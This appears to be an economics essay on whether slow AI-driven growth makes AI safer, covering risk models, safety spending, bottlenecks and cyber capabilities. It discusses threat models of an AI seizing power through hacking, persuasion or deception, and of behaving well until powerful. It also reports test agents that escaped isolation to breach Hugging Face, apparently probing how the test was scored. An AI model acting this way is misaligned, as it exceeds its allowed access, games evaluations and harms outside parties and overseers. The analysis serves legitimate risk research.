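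In the World Bank slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes invention, which produces new methods and capabilities, from innovation, which turns them into products, and diffusion, in which people adopt the products and adapt to them. Slow diffusion is enough to keep growth slow, but a capability's inventors and first customers can use it long before most of the economy does.

The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the Substack writer oliviahelens, says that gradual impacts don't imply that AI is normal. She thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but she doesn't think that is the important question. Whether or not "normal" is the right word, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for safety depends on what a capable AI can do before it is widely used.

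### Four reasons why slow change might be safer

Slow change gives institutions time to adapt. Legislators can pass a law, see where it fails and amend it. Regulators can hire people who understand the technology, and researchers can work out how to control it. This is a good reason to expect lower catastrophic risk if the danger arrives with widespread use. But suppose AI can help someone design a pandemic virus ten years before most hospitals have adopted it. Slow adoption by hospitals gives the authorities no extra time, because the authorities need to be ready when the capability appears.

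Small failures can also provide warnings. If a few firms try a system first and it goes wrong, others can learn from the accident before they depend on the system themselves. But a system with few users also produces few accidents. A fault that shows up once in 10,000 uses has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in the first 1,000. With a million uses, people would see it about 100 times. Slow adoption therefore leaves more time to respond to a warning but delays the warning. Small failures also help only if they resemble a catastrophic one, and they may not if a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise.

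As long as people do some of the essential tasks, they can refuse to take part in a harmful plan. An engineer can decline to connect a system to the power grid, and a bank can stop a payment. Bottlenecks make this protection last longer, but it depends on the people involved understanding what they are approving, and on everyone with access to a capable AI keeping such people in place. The software company that He and colleagues studied let more code through without a human reviewer when there was too much to review, and a criminal group would have no reason to keep a reviewer at all.

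People could also lose control without a sudden crisis. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) include gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence bit by bit, among the existential risks. Slow adoption would delay this, but there might never be a single event alarming enough to make anyone stop it.

The physical argument is probably the strongest of the four. A hostile AI would need electricity, chips and repairs, all of which people currently provide. Building enough robots to take over this work would take years. Until then, an AI that wanted to keep running would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, however intelligent it was. But this doesn't protect against a person who uses AI as a weapon. Jones gives the example of a virus more lethal than Ebola that takes three months to cause symptoms. Making it would require a laboratory, but not an automated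 economy.

### Risk per year and years of risk

Slower development can lower the risk of catastrophe each year but raise the total risk, because the dangerous period lasts longer. Suppose fast development carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe every year for ten years, after which the danger is over. The total risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. Now suppose slower development cuts the yearly risk to 0.2 percent but makes the dangerous period last 100 years. The total risk is then 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

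| Yearly risk | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 years | 9.6% |
| 0.2% | 50 years | 9.5% |
| 0.2% | 100 years | 18.1% |
| 0.1% | 100 years | 9.5% |
| 0.05% | 100 years | 4.9% |

If the dangerous period becomes ten times as long, the yearly risk has to fall by more than a factor of ten for the slower path to be safer. Whether that is plausible depends on where the danger comes from.

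Some dangers last as long as a technology exists. A nuclear missile can be launched by mistake in any year, and a deployed AI system can act against its developers' wishes in any month. In a model of AI development, the economist Li Gan calls this "state hazard" and contrasts it with "step hazard", the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026). Taking the same steps more slowly adds months of state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged.

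Slowing down reduces the danger that comes from speed. If companies release models faster than anyone can test them, spreading out the releases makes each one safer. The argument from slow growth to safety assumes that most of the danger is of this kind, or that people will use the extra years to make the technology safer.

### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model

The best-known model of this trade-off suggests that faster progress is often safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the yearly risk δ depends only on the level of technology, A. They add up the risk across technology levels instead of across years:

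X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

X is cumulative risk, and Ȧ is the speed of progress, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent at each level. The chance of survival is e⁻ˣ. Suppose the world must pass through three stages with yearly risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 percent before it becomes safe. If each stage lasts 20 years, X is 0.14 and the chance of catastrophe is 13 percent. If each stage lasts 10 years, the chance is about 7 percent.

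This argument works only if a safe future is possible. If the yearly risk never falls toward zero, catastrophe is certain in the long run, however fast growth is. It is also certain if technology stops advancing at a level that is already risky.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then give a reason to expect a safer future. A planner decides what fraction x of possible consumption people will enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is

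δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

where δ̄ is a constant. More advanced technology raises the risk, and sacrificing consumption lowers it. Because β exceeds α, people could put all the gains from new technology into safety and see the risk fall without consuming less than before.

Poor societies in this model give up no consumption for safety, because consumption is too valuable to them. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. The yearly risk rises at first and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. Faster growth helps because people spend less time at each dangerous level and become willing to give up consumption for safety sooner. The risk falls fast enough for long-run survival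 only if the value of an extra dollar drops quickly as people get richer, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports.

In the numerical example, the risk today is 0.1 percent a year, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Much of the danger is also very distant. The yearly risk eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes some 170 years to halve. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version, one reader asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually talk about the next 20 to 100.

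The result also depends on the source of the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider risk that comes from developing technology by multiplying the formula by Ȧ^ζ, where ζ (zeta) measures how strongly speed raises the yearly risk. If progress becomes twice as fast and safety policy doesn't change, the world spends half as long at each level:

| ζ | Yearly risk when progress is twice as fast | Cumulative risk over the same progress |
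|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.5 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.7 |
| 1 | × 2 | unchanged |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 |

Anyone who thinks slow change is much safer must therefore believe that ζ is well above 1, and higher still if people respond to faster progress by taking more precautions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates this response, because it treats one safety measure as if it covered every experiment under way at the time. Testing wastewater for new diseases might cover them all, but each laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

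### Technology in general and AI in particular

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that every technology speeds up equally, including vaccines and other defences. They give a counterexample in which safety improves as years pass, regardless of how fast technology advances. In that case, fast enough technological growth makes catastrophe certain where survival would otherwise have been possible. This is close to the concern that institutions need time to adapt. Laws and international agreements may take years to negotiate no matter what AI can do, whereas AI might speed up the search for ways to control AI.

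Bottlenecks create another problem for applying the model to AI. In the model, A raises both danger and output, so people have more to spend on safety as the need for it grows. Suppose instead that AI multiplies the danger by ten while bottlenecks hold the rise in output to 20 percent. If α is 1 and β is 2, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, people can return the risk to its old level by consuming 32 percent of what they could. They would still consume three times as much as before if output had also risen tenfold, but with output up only 20 percent, they would have to consume 62 percent less. Few governments would ask for that, so slow growth combined with rapidly improving AI could be more dangerous in this model than fast growth in both.

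The argument also assumes that the planner has good judgment. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objects that countries, however rich, may pay for dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. Growiec and Prettner say that a lack of coordination could prevent the risk from falling. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

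The commentator James Pethokoukis uses the 2024 paper to argue in *AI acceleration*, published in Faster, Please!, that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper gives this claim only limited support, because it concerns broad progress and explicitly does not argue against regulating risky technologies. In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state the conclusion more carefully, finding that some positive rate of technological growth minimises total risk and that this rate "may easily be high". Growth above that rate adds to the risk. Slow growth could therefore be below or above the safest rate, and we can't use the model to determine which without numbers for AI that nobody has.

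### Turning delay into protection

Gan's model is specific to AI and covers a much shorter period. A company divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that makes every later AI model less dangerous. The main unknown is how productive safety research is.

Gan's numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly all cognitive work in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people irreversibly lose control along the way. The regulator wants to cap the monthly risk at around 1 percent and delay progress by no more than 12 months. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the cap, so safety research has to halve the risk nearly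 six times to meet it. If the company put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.

That fits within the 30 months available. If safety research were half as productive, the work would take over 34 months and the regulator could not keep both promises. Under one policy that lets the regulator keep both, the company works only on safety at first, then resumes development on the original schedule while still using its spare compute for safety. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent.

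Under this policy, Gan's company stops making AI more capable and moves its compute to safety. Bottlenecks cause a very different delay, because when hospitals are slow to buy AI or builders cannot get permits, nobody has to stop training stronger models or do more safety research. The economy may take decades longer to change while AI companies get no extra time to make their systems safe. Slow adoption might reduce the companies' revenue and so slow their research, but the benefit would then come from slower AI progress and not directly from slow growth.

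### Jones on safety spending

Jones expects bottlenecks to delay the economic effects of AI and concludes that people should use that time to prepare. His calculation of how much to spend on safety shows how low the risk would have to be before people could reasonably ignore it.

During the COVID pandemic, Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) argues that if the risk from AI is at least as large, similar spending could be worthwhile. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that comes to roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

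This sum shows what removing the risk would be worth, but spending that much might not remove it. Jones therefore builds a model in which spending has diminishing effects and part of the risk is unavoidable. His main case has a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years, half of which people could eliminate in principle. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that avoidable part. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, even if people care nothing about future generations. When he varies the assumptions at random, the best level of spending averages more than 8 percent of GDP.

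The 1 percent risk is lower than the median answer in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, which was 5 or 10 percent depending on the question. If the risk is 0.5 percent, the best level of spending falls to 8.3 percent of GDP. Solving Jones's equation for lower risks shows that spending stops being worthwhile at about 0.24 percent. Slow growth would therefore have to cut a 1 percent risk by about three quarters before the best policy was to spend nothing.

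The effectiveness of spending matters just as much. With the risk back at 1 percent, the best amount to spend is also zero if a year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the avoidable risk. Nobody has measured how much risk spending would remove, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't give the exact number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

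In his February 2026 slides, Jones proposes spending much less than his model implies. He thinks it is easy to justify spending a third of 1 percent of American GDP, or about $100 billion, on safety. By comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of all kinds, though they think a broader definition would give a far higher figure. Jones doesn't expect AI companies to spend enough on their own, because they are racing one another and would bear only part of the harm they risk causing. He suggests that governments consider taxing AI chips and using the revenue to subsidise safety work.

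## Why danger can grow faster than the economy

Jones wants people to use the years before AI transforms the economy to prepare for its dangers, but he no longer thinks those years will be safe. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, he argues that bottlenecks delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms sooner. Output can rise enormously only if machines take over nearly every essential task, but someone who wants to do damage may only have to disrupt one. In his example, a malicious user turns an AI that is better than any human at software engineering against the financial system or a virology laboratory.

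### One broken link

Jones seems to have changed his mind during 2026. In his February slides, he discusses catastrophic risk without connecting it to bottlenecks, but in his May slides he warns that "harms can come quickly". He explained the change in an interview that McDowell (2026) published for Stanford's business school. The slow growth in his simulations had reassured him at first, because if bottlenecks delayed AI-designed viruses by 20 or 30 years, as they delayed the loss of jobs, people would have time to adapt to both.

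Jones then noticed that a chain works differently when the aim is to do damage. If someone makes 17 of a chain's 20 links infinitely strong, the other three still limit its strength, but breaking any one link makes the whole chain useless. He says he is probably more worried than he was a year earlier. He thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos can already hack about as well as the best humans.

He also argues that the danger depends on how many people could cause a catastrophe. The world has survived nuclear weapons so far partly because very few people could launch them. If eight billion people each had a red button, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it in a given year, the chance that somebody pressed it would be over 99.9 percent. With ten million buttons, it would be about 1 percent. Limiting access helps a lot, but slow economic growth doesn't limit access by itself, since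 a company can sell a model to ten million people while growth is still low.

### Gains and losses in the CES formula

Jones doesn't put numbers on the difference between gains and losses, but the CES formula can. Take a sector with a 2 percent cost share, which is about the size of software in the United States, and hold all other output fixed. If the sector's output changes to m times its old level, then

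New output / old output = [0.98 + 0.02 · m^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At σ = 0.3, the exponent on m is about −2.33. As m grows, the sum inside the brackets can fall only from 1 to 0.98. But the second term grows without limit as m shrinks, and is already 4.3 at m = 0.1.

| Change in the sector's output | Total output, σ = 0.3 | Total output, σ = 0.5 | Total output, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes infinite | +0.9% | +2% | no limit |
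| Rises tenfold | +0.9% | +1.8% | +4.7% |
| Doubles | +0.7% | +1.0% | +1.4% |
| Halves | −3.3% | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% | −15% | −4.5% |
| Falls by 99% | −95% | −66% | −9% |

At σ = 0.3, unlimited output from this sector raises total output by about 1 percent, while losing nine tenths of the sector's output cuts the total in half. About six days of that loss would cancel a year of the gain. At σ = 1, multiplying the sector's output by ten raises the total by nearly as much as dividing it by ten lowers it.

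A low σ therefore implies large losses as well as slow growth. An economist who uses a σ of 0.3 to argue that AI will add little to output has to use the same value when estimating the losses from an attack.

The table holds other output fixed. This assumption suits a sudden loss better than a lasting gain, because workers and machines need time to move into a damaged sector or out of an improved one. The next table shows the results at σ = 0.3 if workers and machines can eventually move wherever they are most useful and be equally productive there.

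| Change in the sector's productivity | Before anyone moves | After everyone has moved |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes infinite | +0.9% | +3% |
| Halves | −3.3% | −1.8% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% | −10% |

The gain starts small and grows as people change jobs, while the loss is largest on the first day and shrinks as they adapt. This supports Jones's claim about timing, even in an economy that eventually adjusts well to both.

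However, the formula gives only the cost of losing a sector's output, not the difficulty of destroying it. Taking down one power station does not remove 90 percent of a country's electricity. The estimates of σ also come from ordinary times. In an emergency, backup generators and stockpiles would reduce the damage until they ran out.

### Which sectors and firms matter

A sector's size is a poor guide to how much its failure would hurt. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) compares Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales worth roughly 4 percent of American GDP, so Hulten's theorem, the rule behind Acemoglu's forecast, implies that the same percentage loss of productivity in either would do the same damage. Few people would believe that about a large loss, because shoppers can go to another store but can't easily do without electricity.

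Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. For larger ones, Baqaee and Farhi add a second term. In the simplest case, where each sector's workers stay put, the effect on the logarithm of total output is approximately

λx + ½ · λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/σ) · x²

where λ is the sector's share and x is the logarithm of the change in its productivity. The first term is Hulten's, and it has the same size for a doubling as for a halving. The second contains x², so it has the same sign in both cases, and when σ is below 1 that sign is negative. For a 2 percent sector at σ = 0.3, the first term is plus or minus 1.4 percent and the second is −1.1 percent both times. It takes away most of the gain from doubling and nearly doubles the loss from halving.

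They tested this with a model of 88 American industries (leaving out government), based on data from 1960 to 2005. They gave the industries random good and bad shocks of ordinary size. Over four years, the curvature in production lowered average output by about 1.3 percent when workers couldn't change industries. The model also produced occasional very bad years, although none of the shocks were unusually large. A big loss in oil and gas did more damage than an equal loss in any other industry, including larger ones.

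Baqaee and Farhi use the oil crises of the 1970s as their historical example. They estimate that world oil production fell 13 percent below its earlier trend. Spending on crude oil was 1.8 percent of world output in 1972, so Hulten's rule gives a loss of 0.13 × 1.8, or 0.23 percent of output. But scarcity drove oil's share up to 7.6 percent by 1979. Using the average of the two shares gives a loss of 0.61 percent, almost three times as much.

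They also find that the same curvature lowered American TFP growth by a cumulative 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014, as sectors with slow productivity growth took up more of the economy, which is Baumol's cost disease. Their model therefore attributes both slow growth and large losses to this curvature.

One of their qualifications matters a lot for cyberattacks. Whole sectors are hard to replace, but firms within a sector usually compete, so customers of a damaged firm can go elsewhere. The economy therefore softens losses at a single firm instead of magnifying them. This makes an attack on one bank much less dangerous than an attack on the payment system all banks share. But a flaw in software that every bank uses could turn an attack on one bank into an attack on the whole sector.

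### Kokotajlo's case against watching GDP

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) objected to measuring AI's progress by economic output. He was responding partly to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, so people who accept this definition might expect to see plenty of warning in the economy.

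Kokotajlo thinks we should care about the "point of no return", the day people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come years before or after output accelerates. It could come before because a system exists before most of the economy uses it, and because the abilities that confer power are not the ones that add most to GDP. An AI that is extremely good at hacking, persuasion and planning could gain a decisive advantage for itself, or for whoever controls it, while still running inside one company.

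Even a huge advance in software might barely show up in GDP. If software became infinitely productive over five years, it would add only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, depending on how quickly workers moved to other jobs. That is smaller than the normal fluctuations in American growth. But an AI able to write unlimited software would probably also be a superhuman hacker. If AI research is the narrow activity that speeds up first, the gap between what AI can do and what the economy produces could be even wider.

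The stronger the bottleneck argument is, the less warning of dangerous AI we should expect from GDP. The best reason to keep watching GDP is that people pay for useful things. If AI improves gradually, then before anyone builds a system capable of seizing power, someone will have built a slightly weaker one that could do a great deal of profitable work, and that work should show up in sales and productivity. But according to the bottleneck argument, it would not soon show up in total output.

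Kokotajlo prefers to ask how many AI projects are competing, how similar their systems are, whether small accidents have alerted people, and how seriously those in charge take the risk. These questions are more relevant than questions about GDP, but they are harder to answer, and people can more easily fit the answers to what they already believe.

It's also unclear whether an AI could gain decisive power without a large share of the economy. For years, any hostile AI would need people to keep the electricity on, but it might get their cooperation through money, threats or deception instead of having to replace them. In another essay from 2020, Kokotajlo points to Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires of millions with a few hundred Spaniards or fewer. However, they had tens of thousands of local allies, and disease did much of the damage. The example shows that a small group can take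 over a much larger society, but it's weak evidence of how often that would work.

GDP can miss benefits as well as dangers. Timothy Taylor writes on Conversable Economist that better health could matter more to people than AI's effect on growth. A cure for a common cancer might add decades to millions of lives and barely change measured output.

### Losing control without a crisis

Kokotajlo mostly discusses power that arrives before the economy changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a danger that grows with the economic change, however slow that change is.

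"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does more of this work, institutions have less reason to look after the people they used to depend on. Each company or government that replaces people may gain an advantage over those that don't, so all of them could end up doing it even if most would prefer not to.

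The changes would also reinforce one another. Companies run largely by AI could use their wealth to influence laws, and governments that got most of their revenue from such companies would have a reason to favor them. Citizens might eventually be unable to reverse these changes, even if no AI had planned that outcome or broken a rule.

This mechanism does not require explosive growth. Suppose wages start at 60 percent of all income, and total income then rises tenfold while total wages stay the same, roughly as in Restrepo's economy after AGI. Wages would fall to 6 percent of income, even though nobody's wage has to fall. At 4 percent growth a year, this would take about 59 years. By then, the government would collect most of its taxes from the owners of machines.

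Permanent human bottlenecks would offer some protection. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation where people must always do 3 percent of tasks, workers eventually receive nearly all income, so companies would still need them badly. That would not protect people's political power if the essential tasks were ones such as nursing and teaching, while AI did the policing and fighting. But the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on machines being able to replace people, so someone who is sure that machines can't do this has a good reason to reject it.

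Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers often pay little attention to their citizens. Norway remained a democracy after it became rich from oil, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. The comparison may therefore be a reason to decide who will own and control AI while voters still have leverage. Decades of slow change would give voters time to do this, but they would need to agree that something was wrong while their incomes were still rising.

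### Growth and cyber capability in 2026

The events of 2026 are a limited test of whether AI can become more dangerous while having little effect on output. In July, Smith saw nothing remarkable in American productivity or employment. In September, Moll and Imas put current growth at about 2 percent a year, close to the long-run American average.

AI's ability to attack computer systems changed much more. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's risk level is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, and "Critical" if it could, for instance, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cyber capability for the first time, as a precaution. About seven months later, on 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first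 model at the Critical level.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber capability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

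The breach is fairly good evidence for one part of Kokotajlo's argument. These agents harmed an outside company during a test, so the harm didn't depend on widespread adoption, and nobody could have learned of the danger from productivity figures. The breach is much weaker evidence that AI can cause a catastrophe, because it harmed a single firm, Hugging Face, and did no visible damage to the wider economy.

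A Critical rating is also a company's judgment about what a model can do, not a measure of the harm it will cause. OpenAI restricted access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, which should reduce the harm. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research institute GovAI, notes that few published studies explain how cyber capabilities would lead to social harm, or how much harm they would cause. Two percent growth is also weak evidence against a future explosion in growth, because people who expect one mostly expect it later.

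Even the current damage from cybercrime is uncertain. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, ask what increase in cybercrime, such as 10 percent or a doubling, should lead governments and AI companies to act. Nobody can recognise such an increase without knowing how much cybercrime costs now, and estimates of the worldwide total vary widely, according to GovAI's summary page for the report, *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*. AI could therefore increase the damage considerably before anyone was sure it had.

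### When harm keeps growth low

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth would require, among other things, that no AI-driven cyber incidents destroy economic value. If they are right, harm could cause slow growth. Suppose AI would raise growth from 2 to 5 percent a year, but each year's attacks cost another 2 percent of output. Measured growth would be about 3 percent, and it would be wrong to take that modest figure as a sign of safety.

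Fear of attacks could have the same effect. A bank that doesn't trust AI agents with its accounts will adopt them slowly, and an AI company that can't control its models may have to stop working on them. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Pauses like this are one way danger might slow AI itself, though two weeks is too short to affect national output.

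GDP is also a poor measure of damage, because it counts new production and does not subtract the value of destroyed property. If a government pays contractors to rebuild a damaged power grid, their work adds to GDP. Lost production does reduce GDP, but GDP can recover long before people have replaced everything they lost.

No evidence yet shows that cyber damage has held back American growth in 2026. Growth was about 2 percent before AI could do much hacking, so ordinary bottlenecks and slow adoption can explain it on their own.

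### Defenders use AI too

Nobody has yet used AI to cause a catastrophe, which is some evidence that the risk is low, since people have predicted disasters from many technologies that turned out to be manageable. But a short safe period is weak evidence about rare events. Someone who thought a yearly risk of 1 percent and a yearly risk of 10 percent equally likely should, after one safe year, give the lower figure a probability of only 52 percent. Reaching 90 percent would take about 24 safe years at a constant risk, and the risk won't stay constant if AI keeps improving.

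AI's record in defence is better evidence. CSIS's *Who Pays?* cites Anthropic's claim that large technology companies using Mythos found previously unknown security flaws five to ten times as fast as before. They discovered more than 10,000 within a month of its release. Once a company fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. If companies could eventually find nearly all the serious flaws in their software before releasing it, better AI might favour defenders.

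CSIS also notes that an attacker needs only one effective way in to cause billions of dollars in damage. If defenders fixed 99 percent of 10,000 flaws, 100 would remain. In *A Mythos moment?*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that AI strengthens both sides but that the costs may favour attackers. They expect the outcome to depend on who has the best tools, who can afford the compute to run them, and what each side stands to gain.

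Slow adoption could make this worse. AI might find a software flaw in an hour and write a fix in another, but a hospital may need weeks to test and install it. A criminal group can start using AI without going through a procurement process. The same delays that hold back growth would leave the hospital exposed for longer, so if institutions adopt AI slowly, we should also expect many of them to be slow to defend themselves with it.

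### Attacks have weak links too

Jones's argument about chains also complicates his own conclusion, because an attack can be a chain too. Making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as knowledge, and if any essential step fails, so does the attempt. Defenders therefore need to block only one of those steps. Some of the waiting that slows drug development would also slow a weapon maker, since nobody can be sure what a new virus does without experiments.

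Kremer's O-ring model illustrates how much protection physical bottlenecks offer. Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the attackers have an even chance of completing each. They succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. If AI makes the five intellectual steps certain but doesn't help with the five physical ones, they succeed once in 32. The physical steps still stop most attempts, but each attempt is 32 times as likely to succeed as before.

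Repeated attempts reduce the protection further. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises from 9 percent to 96 percent. Jones says in McDowell's interview that if most AI-designed viruses would fail, someone could have the AI design a hundred. In practice the attempts would not be independent, since a group without a skilled laboratory worker would keep failing for the same reason. That makes control over laboratories and materials more valuable than it would be if the attempts were independent.

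A weapon maker also avoids some of the bottlenecks that slow medicine. A drug company has to show that its product is safe, win a regulator's approval and manufacture enough for every patient. Someone who wants to start an epidemic doesn't need safety evidence or approval, and doesn't need to manufacture at scale because a contagious virus makes its own copies.

Military power usually requires mass production. A country that wants a million new drones needs factories, metal and chips, however good its AI is, so slow industrial growth would limit a military build-up. It would do less to limit what a government could do with the weapons it already has. Better software might let a few officers direct thousands of existing drones that now need thousands of operators, and the government could make that change without a noticeable rise in GDP.
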